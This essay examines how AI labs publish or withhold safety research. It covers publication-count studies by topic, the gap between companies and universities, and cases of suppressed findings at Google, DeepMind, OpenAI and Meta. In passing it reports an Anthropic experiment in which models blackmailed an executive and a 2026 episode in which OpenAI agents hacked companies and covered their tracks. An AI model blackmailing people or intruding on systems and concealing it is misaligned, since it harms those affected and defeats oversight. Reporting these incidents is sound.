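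The career data partly fit this pattern. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, researchers at other companies who published an AI paper had roughly double the usual chance of moving to one of the six top firms the next year. Among people already at those six firms, publishing had no clear relationship with whether they still worked at one of them a year later. But a move from Google to Meta would count as staying, so the result doesn't show whether papers help people move between rival labs.

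How easily a lab can pay researchers to stop publishing also depends on why they publish. In *The Price of Silence* (2011), Roach and Sauermann found that, other things being equal, life scientists who valued publishing mainly for their careers asked for less compensation to give it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This makes sense, because money can replace the higher salary a paper might have led to, but it can't make up for a discovery going unshared. Researchers who publish for their careers may also be less of a bargain for a lab that allows publication, since their papers attract rival offers.

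Labs might have to pay safety researchers a lot to give up publishing if many of those researchers want other labs to use their findings. The 2014 survey suggests this, because scientists who cared more about contributing to society put a higher price on publishing. But a safety researcher might accept secrecy because making the lab's own model safer also feels useful. None of these studies separately measured the price researchers put on safety papers. Miserocchi and colleagues came closest, finding a large drop in computer security papers, but that field covers subjects such as cryptography, and most work on alignment or interpretability would fall under AI.

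The AI studies also mostly describe an earlier period. Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Miserocchi and colleagues' data end in 2023, but they tracked output for five years after each move, so the moves took place no later than 2018. Their six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Facebook were publishing much of their AI research in those years, yet the researchers that they and the other firms hired published less than half as much as they would have on the tenure track. Researchers who join a lab under today's stricter rules may publish even less.

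## What publication counts show about safety and capabilities research

Researchers publish less after they join technology companies, but studies of their careers don't show which work goes unpublished. If labs release safety work more freely than capabilities work, most of the unpublished work should be about capabilities. Several groups have counted the papers that labs and universities publish and sorted them by topic.

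These counts can't show how freely a lab releases safety research, because outsiders can count only the papers it published. We would also need to know how many safety and capabilities projects the lab finished.

### Why a lab's papers don't reveal its priorities

Suppose a lab finishes 30 safety projects and 70 capabilities projects in a year, then publishes one paper on each of 24 safety projects and 6 capabilities projects. Safety accounts for 80% of its papers but only 30% of its projects. This is the denominator problem, which arises because the number of projects is secret and readers can only divide by the number of papers.

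This lab does favour safety, since it released 80% of its safety work and about 9% of its capabilities work. But very different labs could produce the same 30 papers:

| Illustrative lab | Safety projects finished | Capabilities projects finished | Safety projects published | Capabilities projects published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 24 (80%) | 6 (9%) |
| B | 80 | 20 | 24 (30%) | 6 (30%) |
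| C | 240 | 12 | 24 (10%) | 6 (50%) |

Lab B treats both kinds of work alike, and lab C hides most of its safety research. Lab C probably doesn't exist, but its papers alone wouldn't tell us so. In general,

published safety ÷ published capabilities = (finished safety ÷ finished capabilities) × (*p* ÷ *q*),

where *p* is the fraction of safety projects that the lab releases and *q* is the fraction of capabilities projects. For lab A, this is 4 = 0.43 × 9.3. An outsider sees the 4 and has to guess the rest.

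Trends can mislead in the same way. If lab A had published the same 24 safety papers and 36 capabilities papers the year before, its safety share would have doubled from 40% to 80% without any extra safety work. Labs' safety shares may have risen this way after ChatGPT appeared. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, companies spent a decade recruiting academics with the promise that they could continue to publish, then began asking staff to keep their advances secret.

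However much work labs leave unpublished, a list of their papers shows what other researchers can read and build on, and which safety topics get the most public attention. But it can't show how much of a lab's effort goes into safety, or which lab takes safety most seriously.

### Which safety topics the leading labs publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if the company had put it on its website or if the first author worked there. Almost two-thirds were about human feedback (31 papers) or interpretability (19). The study is more useful as a baseline for topics than as a test of whether labs release safety work more freely than other work, which it can't show because it counted only safety papers.

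In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers. Most safety papers come from outside the labs. At three of the largest conferences, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed to only about a tenth of those accepted since 2019.

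| Safety topic | Three labs | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and other ways to train or supervise models | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness, including attacks on models | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 11% | 0.5% |
| Models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it | 1% | 0.1% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0% | 0.9% |
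| Limiting the damage a disobedient model could do | 0% | 0.1% |

The two studies define topics differently, so small differences between their figures mean little. The difference for testing is large, though some of it arises because Silva and Oduro put tests of harm and trustworthiness in a separate category, which holds another 4% of the conference papers.

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives that could explain the labs' choices: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful models. They left out the values of companies' leaders and staff because they couldn't tell how those would affect the choice of topic.

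The clearest reason to work on human feedback is that it makes AI systems more useful. But usefulness is also a reason not to work on power-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to gather money or influence as a means to other goals. A system that runs a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and limiting that behavior may make it less valuable.

Regulation partly explains the labs' interest in tests. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model is safe, and a lab that designs the tests itself can fit them to the way it works and can also make them easy to pass.

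Delaney and colleagues expect most customers to take little notice of interpretability, but they think impressive results will help labs hire because technical experts can appreciate them. Dario Amodei has likewise described interpretability as a way to attract recruits. But Anthropic wrote 12 of the labs' interpretability papers, so the topic may be prominent more because of that company's history than because of an incentive all labs share.

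Interpretability is even more prominent at the conferences than in the labs' papers. University researchers can study it without the largest models, and it is well suited to publication. So interpretability may help labs recruit, but hiring isn't needed to explain its popularity.

Companies have less incentive to study two other topics. Research on deliberately flawed models could alarm the public, encourage new regulation and make it easier to prove in court that a company knew about a danger. When several companies' systems interact badly, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent the problem. Delaney and colleagues expected both topics to progress slowly without outside funding. Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which models blackmailed an executive is close to the first topic. The company has since published several studies of deliberately flawed models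 on its website, where conference counts miss them.

The denominator problem also affects the shares of different safety topics. Labs have strong reasons to work on robustness, because customers want models that behave predictably, but security concerns may keep some of the results private. Robustness therefore probably makes up more of the labs' safety work than the 13% in the table. Interpretability work is less risky to publish, so its share of published safety papers may be larger than its share of the work.

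The hiring rule doesn't easily explain the papers on human feedback. A lab that follows the rule should usually withhold safety techniques that also improve its product, yet human feedback has the most obvious commercial value of any topic and the most papers. Rivals may already have known the basic method, in which case labs would have lost less by publishing new papers on it. The topic also includes work that is far from commercial use, such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person decides which is right. The total therefore doesn't show whether labs gave away valuable methods.

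### Companies compared with universities

Universities rarely stop their staff from publishing, so their papers should reflect their research more closely than AI labs' papers reflect theirs. If labs hold back capabilities work, safety should make up a larger share of their papers than of universities' papers, unless labs do proportionally less safety research.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out papers on "safety and reliability", a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy.

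They found 383 such papers from the companies and 795 from the universities, or about 15% and 12% of each group's generative AI papers. Their summary table lists totals of 2,157 and 6,104 for "all" generative AI, which would make the shares 18% and 13%. But those totals must leave out the safety papers, because the four figures add up to exactly 9,439.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. By this count, the companies published about 20 safety papers for every 100 other papers, and the universities about 14.

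If companies and universities did the same mix of research, the companies would have been about 1.4 times as likely to publish a safety project as any other project. If the companies did half as much safety research as universities, relative to everything else, they would have been nearly three times as likely. Both figures are far below lab A's ninefold preference. The comparison is therefore consistent with companies releasing safety work more freely, but it doesn't suggest that they kept nearly all their other research secret over this period.

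Even the modest gap between the companies' and universities' shares of safety papers may come from how Strauss and colleagues built their collection. They took Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites and from Delaney and colleagues' list, which contains only safety papers. After the adjustment for authorship, the two labs account for about 126 of the 1,527 company papers. If at least 84 of those were about safety, the other three companies' share of safety papers was no larger than the universities'.

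Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, published most of the company papers (969 of 1,527). Much of the study period came before labs tightened their publication rules, so the same comparison for 2026 alone might look quite different.

Company papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for university papers, and OpenAI's averaged 278. A researcher at a lab may therefore publish less than one at a university and still become better known. Part of the citation gap may come from publication review, if it favours the most impressive work.

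### The fall in Google DeepMind's output

A drop in the number of papers is more informative than a change in the share about safety, because it leaves the public with less to read whatever the lab is doing in private. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and that the fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have held back papers for competitive reasons, as the Financial Times reported, and that it was also changing from a research lab into the developer of the Gemini products.

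But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no obvious reason to become secretive. Nor was the field shrinking, since the ten conferences accepted 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, by Silva and Oduro's count. Perhaps the database that Strauss and colleagues used was slow to add recent papers. That would exaggerate Google DeepMind's fall too, although it wouldn't easily explain why that fall was the steepest.

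If Google DeepMind were releasing papers selectively, its output of safety papers should have fallen by less than its output of capabilities papers. The figures don't show whether this happened, because they cover all of its papers on generative AI together.

### What labs list on their own websites

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure how the share of each lab's research that was about safety had changed. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the chances that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

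The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as "the safety company" mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

This conclusion is weak because Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate website for its alignment team, which Finke's count missed. Posts there include studies of whether models are honest and whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach an answer. If Anthropic moved safety posts from its main site to the alignment site, the safety share on the main site would fall even if the company was publishing more safety work than before. Finke also suggests that the share may have fallen simply because the people who build products such as Claude Code began to post more.

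Google DeepMind's publication counts are hard to compare with other labs' because it also does a lot of scientific research that reveals little about how to build a better chatbot. Suppose it publishes 20 safety papers, 20 capabilities papers and 60 papers on subjects such as biology and weather. Safety papers then make up 20% of its total. At a lab with the same number of safety and capabilities papers but no science department, they would make up 50%. Neither figure includes the capabilities work that the two labs keep private.

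OpenAI's rise is just as hard to interpret, because a lab that stops describing its training methods will seem to care more about safety. Finke also notes that OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts on its blog, and that a company blog isn't comparable to an index of papers. In Finke's view, the method's biggest fault is that it weights every item equally, so a short post about a weekend's experiment counts as much as a report on a year's work by a large team.

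### How fast safety research has grown

Conference counts avoid part of the denominator problem, because every accepted paper is public. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. It has continued to rise, reaching about 8% at two of the largest conferences in 2026.

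A drop in labs' capabilities submissions can't explain much of this rise. The conferences nearly tripled in size, from 6,946 papers to 20,160. They would have had to shrink to about 530 papers for 34 safety papers to make up 6.4% of the total.

The size of the increase depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition, based on the one in leading AI companies' safety frameworks. It covers aligning, understanding and securing highly capable systems, but leaves out most work on discrimination, privacy and the reliability of simpler models. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts for a much wider set of terms, including fairness, toxic language and factual errors.

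| | Silva and Oduro | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | Narrow | Broad |
| Method | Language models read titles and abstracts | Keyword search of titles and abstracts |
| Starting share | 0.5% (2020) | About 9% (2022) |
| Share in 2025 | 6.4% | About 12% |

Safety research as narrowly defined was a tiny field, and its share of AI research has grown about 13-fold in five years. The broad definition covers a field that was already large and has grown by about a third in three years. It includes research on bias and harmful language, which was common before ChatGPT and so raises the starting point without adding much to the later growth.

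*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) shows how much the number of safety papers can depend on how safety is defined. It covers 6,442 papers that matched a keyword from a list of safety terms or a list of ethics terms and that a language model then judged relevant. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Including the papers that matched both increases the safety total by 21%, and including the ethics papers as well more than doubles it.

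The choice of definition also matters for judging labs. A lab's study of bias in hiring software counts as safety research under the broad definition but probably not under the narrow one. Strauss and colleagues' broad category therefore credits companies for papers that Silva and Oduro would have left out.

Sorting papers by machine adds some error, but not enough to cast doubt on the trend. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat the initial sorting on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper was about safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that topic was central enough to keep the paper in the study. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of the disagreements on the second question and sided with the original model in 29.

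Most of the papers come from outside the labs, so the field's rapid growth doesn't mean that labs have become more open. But the growth does affect the labour market. Labs can now judge more potential recruits by their published safety papers, and more of those recruits may expect to keep publishing.

### Topics that both companies and universities neglect

Strauss and colleagues searched their collection of papers for subjects that matter once people are using AI products: medicine, finance, advertising and hiring, misinformation, factual errors, copyright, audits, and behaviour such as flattery or persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered any of them.

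| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |

The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. The companies published almost as many papers on factual and coding errors as the universities did, and these made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output as of the universities'. Such errors make a product less useful, so a company has a commercial reason to study them, while a paper on how its chatbot spreads misinformation is more likely to be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

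A keyword search will miss papers that use other words. Strauss and colleagues searched for "hospital" and "clinician", for example, so they could have missed a study of medical advice that used neither. They used the same method for companies and universities, though, so it is unlikely to explain why companies lag so far behind on some subjects and not others.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found an even bigger gap in research on how AI affects people's minds. Of about 18,000 papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025, ten dealt with mental health or human thinking. Across all the years they searched, they found two papers on addiction to chatbots and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work.

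Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the reports that seven American and Chinese developers issued with their models between 2022 and 2025. The reports discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start. Hacking and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons received more attention in the last two years, while addiction and deskilling received very little. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted any discussion of a risk, even if the company did nothing about it.

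They suggest several reasons but acknowledge that these are based largely on their own perceptions. Companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers or that would make customers distrust the product. Researchers prefer problems they can measure quickly, and a violent sentence is easier to detect than a dependence that develops over months. Academics also tend to follow the companies' lead. A company has little financial reason to encourage people to use its chatbot less, so work on dependence lacks the usual commercial rewards of safety work.

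Publication review can't be the main cause of gaps this wide, because universities have them too, and a lab can't suppress a paper that a university researcher writes without its help. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements of models and fewer than 1% used evidence from systems in use, which suggests that the habit is common across the whole field. They were studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 abstracts named a Black community.

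Secrecy may still explain some of the missing university papers, because companies keep data from outsiders. They record what people ask their chatbots, how long people stay and what goes wrong, and Strauss and colleagues argue that university researchers can't study everyday harms properly without these records.

This weakens the bargaining power of researchers who want to study these harms. An interpretability researcher whose lab blocks a paper can continue much of the work at a university, using smaller models. A researcher who studies addiction using a company's chat records would lose access to them by leaving, and few other employers have similar data.

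## Safety findings that labs delayed, blocked or reworded

Counts of published papers leave out papers that a lab blocked. Outsiders learn about those mainly when a dispute leads an employee to leak an email, talk to a reporter or resign. The best-documented disputes took place at Google, OpenAI and Meta. Some concerned harms outside most definitions of AI safety, such as economic damage or the abuse of children in virtual reality, but the companies had similar reasons to want control over the findings.

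### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The title compares language models to parrots because they imitate language without understanding it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft from Emily Bender, a co-author and University of Washington linguist.

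The draft warned of four risks. Training large models takes a lot of money and electricity. The models learn from so much text that nobody can check it all for racist or abusive language. Work on them draws effort away from research on systems that might understand language, or that could learn from smaller, better-chosen datasets. And they write so fluently that people can use them to deceive others. None of this would have taught a competitor how to build a better model, but Google's search engine relied on the technology the paper criticised.

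Jeff Dean's stated objection, that the draft ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, had some substance. The draft cited a study which estimated that training a model with one especially demanding method produced 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide. The same study estimated 1,438 pounds for BERT, the Google model used in search. Readers who saw only the larger figure would overestimate the emissions from training a typical model.

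But the draft had 128 references and did mention some work on reducing models' size and computing costs, though it described that work as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

Missing references are also fairly easy to fix. In the email that Platformer published, Gebru says that her manager could read her the criticisms from a "privileged and confidential" document but couldn't tell her who had written them. She replied with detailed questions and was again ordered to retract the paper. The conference was also going to review the paper, so the authors would probably have had a chance to revise it. Google's refusal to discuss changes suggests that the paper's quality wasn't the company's only concern.

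Gebru then told Google that she would leave unless it met several conditions. According to Dean, one condition was that Google name everyone he had consulted. Google treated her ultimatum as a resignation. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest, and VentureBeat reported that some computer scientists were refusing to review Google's papers for conferences.

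The authors still presented the paper at a conference in 2021, according to the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page. Having authors outside Google probably helped. Bender had tenure and could speak to reporters, but she asked them not to name the Google authors, who might have faced repercussions. Google later fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru and worked on the paper, and eventually restructured its responsible AI department, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023).

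### Softer wording at Google

Google began its extra review of research on "sensitive topics" in June 2020, according to three employees cited in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). The reporters could not establish whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through this review, but they found that Google had asked researchers on at least three other papers not to show its technology in a bad light.

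The study of recommendation systems lost its gloomy tone, and its authors also removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. The manager who asked for a positive tone had added that "this doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges", so the request was not simply an order to conceal them.

The draft of another paper, on teaching AI to understand a foreign language, referred to mistakes by Google Translate. Reviewers asked for a change, and the published version stated in one sentence that Google Translate had been used and in another that the method included fixing inaccurate translations. Readers could still work out that Google's product had made the errors, but only by connecting the two sentences.

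In the third paper, on language models that reproduce their training data, the authors removed only the passages on copyright and European privacy law.

In all three cases Google allowed publication but weakened the stated link between a harm and the company. Mitchell told Reuters that stopping papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment, though Dean had said that it was improving its review process and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Four disputed papers would be about 2% of those, but the true share could be much higher because reporters could find only the cases that someone was willing to describe.

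### Google DeepMind's rules of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former scientists at the lab told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

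Besides imposing a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI, the lab refused to release some papers at all. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers containing sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. The sensitive information could help competitors. They usually learn little from a comparison about how to build a better model, but customers could use it to choose one.

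The scientists blamed a change in priorities. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, in 2023, and teams working on Gemini then got more resources than research teams. One former employee said that the company had begun to care less about "research for the public good". Another source called a ban on publishing "a career killer". Some researchers left because of the rules, which were also one of Nicholas Carlini's reasons for leaving.

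According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. This is compatible with most of what the scientists said, since a lab can publish a lot while withholding its most valuable or embarrassing work.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab held back a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, as well as work that showed its own models performing worse. Scientists said managers worried that exposing a rival's flaws would look "hostile".

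DeepMind responded by citing responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a company about a flaw privately and giving it time to fix the problem before publishing, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*. This is a good reason to delay a paper, but not to block it permanently. DeepMind had also previously let researchers publish a paper that embarrassed OpenAI. That paper showed that ChatGPT could reveal people's personal details from its training data, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*. The lab's attitude may have changed by the time of the blocked paper, or the newer flaw may have been harder to fix.

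A paper on OpenAI's weaknesses would reveal nothing about Gemini to competitors, so the simple rule for publication would favour releasing it. But OpenAI's researchers could respond by finding and publishing flaws in Gemini. If both companies hold back to avoid this, both look better and their users know less about the risks.

### OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in September 2025. Cunningham wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the economics team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of the team had also left. WIRED's sources accused the company of playing down AI's harmful effects on the economy.

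Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a memo to staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. A company that sells AI has some duty to help with the problems it causes, but OpenAI could publish an estimate of job losses before anyone had a remedy, and governments might need the estimate to find one.

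Dean had similarly complained that "Stochastic Parrots" dwelled on harms without discussing efforts to address them. A rule that papers must offer a solution to every problem they report would delay the most serious findings longest, since serious problems tend to be the hardest to solve.

The evidence here is weaker than in Google's case, where outsiders could read the emails and eventually the paper. WIRED relied on four unnamed sources, and the dispute seems to have been more about the general direction of the research than about a single blocked result. OpenAI released some of the team's work, including a study of how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote. Cunningham now measures AI capabilities at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham* page.

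### Meta's research group and its child-safety studies

Meta's extra round of review in 2025 applied to FAIR, the research group Yann LeCun co-founded in 2013. The company wanted FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors, according to The Information. LeCun told colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* mentions two other grievances, Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its superintelligence lab and the prevailing approach to language models, which LeCun rejects. The dispute was about researchers' freedom in general rather than a particular safety finding.

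Much more specific allegations came from people who studied the safety of Meta's other products. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) described his six years as a researcher at the company to a US Senate subcommittee. In one study of people using Meta's virtual-reality headsets, 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks, including 39% who reported rudeness and 14% who reported physical sexual advances. Among women, 23% had received verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men.

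Sattizahn says Meta told him to present these harms as a problem for the whole industry rather than one specific to Meta. He says the company then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. When his team learned that adults or other users were demanding sex acts and nude photos from children in Germany, he says, Meta ordered him to erase the evidence.

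According to Sattizahn, researchers studying sensitive subjects had to get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. Guidance quoted in a letter from Senator Blackburn's office barred survey questions that might lead teenagers to talk about dieting or body image. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that whistleblowers claimed the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

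This kind of control starts much earlier than publication review. If a lab never studies a question, it has no paper to block, and even a complete list of its finished projects would not show that the question was left out.

Meta introduced many of these controls after Frances Haugen, another former employee, disclosed internal research on teenagers' mental health in 2021. Her leak informed the public but also gave the company a reason to record less. The controls could also hinder safety work inside Meta. Sattizahn says Meta's law-enforcement team investigated the use of the company's smart glasses in the 2025 New Orleans terrorist attack but could not share information that would have helped product teams make later devices safer.

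Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and said the company had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025) rejects that reply as untruthful in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. The researchers allege that lawyers blocked particular questions, which could have happened without a blanket ban. In separate written answers, Sattizahn (2025) cites sworn declarations from six current and former employees, along with thousands of pages of documents. The witnesses are hostile to Meta, but they risked more by testifying under their own names than the anonymous sources in the DeepMind and OpenAI cases did by talking to reporters.

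### Disputes in 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. They say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. It said publicly that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

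That summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked into companies and tried to cover their tracks. Outside researchers had good reason to want details of such behaviour, though OpenAI could reasonably treat some of those details as sensitive. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing exactly what the three fired employees shared. Whoever is right, the firings could frighten other safety staff, as the three warned, because people who are unsure what they may share will probably share less.

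David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same month. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, The News International reports. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. Haste could weaken a system card even if nobody censored it, because a hurried author has less time to follow up a worrying result.

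Google's reorganisation could give concerns about its public image more influence over safety work. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the transfer of a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to the global affairs department. Critics fear that the team will lose its independence and its access to the information it needs. The move doesn't by itself suppress any findings, but it would put the people who assess harms in the same department as those who deal with governments.

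DeepMind staff also protested that autumn against the lifelong ban on criticising the company. Some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* in an internal discussion, according to Wilkins. One argued that speaking out is often "the only way that people find out about the harms". Such a ban can also hide problems with publication review, because researchers may not be free to complain when the lab blocks their papers.

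### Sorting the cases by motive

The changes a company makes to a safety paper can be better evidence of its motive than the reasons it gives its staff. A reviewer worried about danger is likely to delete instructions for an attack but keep the warning, while one protecting a commercial lead is likely to delete the method. A reviewer concerned about the company's image is likely to soften the tone and cut some mentions of its products, and one who fears lawsuits is likely to remove legal conclusions or the evidence itself.

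| Case | Motive that fits best | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Google: "Stochastic Parrots" | Image | Commercial advantage, sincere scientific objections |
| Google: recommendation and translation papers | Image | Commercial advantage |
| Google: models that reproduce training data | Legal exposure | Image |
| DeepMind: embargo on strategic papers | Commercial advantage | Danger |
| DeepMind: comparisons unflattering to Gemini | Image | Commercial advantage |
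| DeepMind: weaknesses in ChatGPT | Image | Danger, fear of retaliation |
| OpenAI: economic research | Image | Influence over regulation |
| Meta: extra review for FAIR | Commercial advantage | Control over the group's direction |
| Meta: harm in virtual reality | Legal exposure | Image, commercial advantage |

When a finding concerns a product, it is hard to tell whether a lab is protecting its image or its commercial advantage, because a worse reputation means fewer customers. DeepMind may have blocked a comparison paper to protect Gemini's reputation, its sales or both. It can be just as hard to tell whether a lab withheld information because it was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in 2026.

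Legal exposure explains Meta's alleged destruction of recordings and notes better than concern for its image alone. Meta could have protected its image by keeping the studies secret, but a court or a Senate committee can demand secret documents. Fear of another leak like Haugen's could also have been a motive.

The danger of publishing isn't the best explanation for any case in the table, but that doesn't mean it rarely leads labs to withhold work. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, the reason reflected well on the company, so it announced the decision itself and nobody had to leak it.

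Most of these cases don't fit the simple rule, in which a lab weighs savings on pay and hiring only against what its rivals learn. "Stochastic Parrots" and the virtual-reality surveys would have given rivals very little. To cover such cases, the rule needs another term, *R*, for the expected cost of embarrassment and legal trouble. The lab then publishes if

*n* × *w* × *d* + *h* > *L* + *R*.

In the earlier example, an ordinary safety paper saved the lab $500,000 and had a leakage cost of $100,000, so the lab published it. If the paper also created a 1% chance of a $100 million lawsuit, *R* would be 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million, the total cost would rise to $1.1 million, and the lab would withhold the paper. The lab would still publish a reassuring safety paper with the same leakage cost and no legal risk. Labs could therefore release more safety work than capabilities work and still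 suppress the findings that matter most to the public.

### Cases that nobody reports

Nearly all these disputes became public because someone resigned, lost a job, testified or talked to a reporter. Many researchers whose work a lab blocks presumably do none of these things. They may agree with the decision, need the salary or fear that a complaint would end their career. Others may avoid risky subjects from the start, so the lab has nothing to block. The cases that outsiders see are therefore not typical of all cases, which economists call a selection problem.

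The cases that reach the press can give a false impression of why labs block papers, as well as how many they block. Suppose a lab blocks 60 papers to protect its commercial lead and 20 to protect its image. Researchers may accept the commercial decisions as a normal part of working for a company but resent the decisions about image. If 5% of the commercial cases and 50% of the image cases reach the press, outsiders will hear about three commercial cases and ten about image. They would conclude that the lab cares mostly about its image, though it blocked three times as many papers for commercial reasons.

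Companies also differ in how easily their staff can speak out. Google appears often in this history, partly because it employed many researchers who expected to publish and were ready to protest when they couldn't. A lab where everyone accepted secrecy on joining might block far more work without any scandal. The small number of public disputes at Anthropic could reflect a liberal publication policy, loyal staff or both.

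If a researcher threatens to leave and the lab then releases the paper, neither side has much reason to tell a reporter. The known cases therefore probably understate how often labs release papers for fear of losing staff, just as they understate how often labs block papers.

### Whether fear of losing staff restrained the companies

Google dropped its lifelong non-disparagement clause for new recruits, which is the clearest concession to people it might want to hire. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the company also says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees, but researchers still want the old contracts changed. Bad publicity or doubts about the clause's legality could also explain the change, which affected what people may say rather than which papers they may publish.

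The paper on models that reproduce training data may be another partial success for staff, since it kept its main finding after a long argument with reviewers. The researchers had some bargaining power, though nothing suggests that they threatened to leave.

Google did not back down in the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", even though it risked losing Gebru, a respected team leader. Dean promised to improve the review process only after Gebru had left and staff had protested, and Google still dismissed Mitchell. At OpenAI, Kwon also wrote his memo after a resignation, but he defended the company's approach instead of offering researchers more freedom. DeepMind did not promise to release the blocked papers when it replied to the Financial Times.

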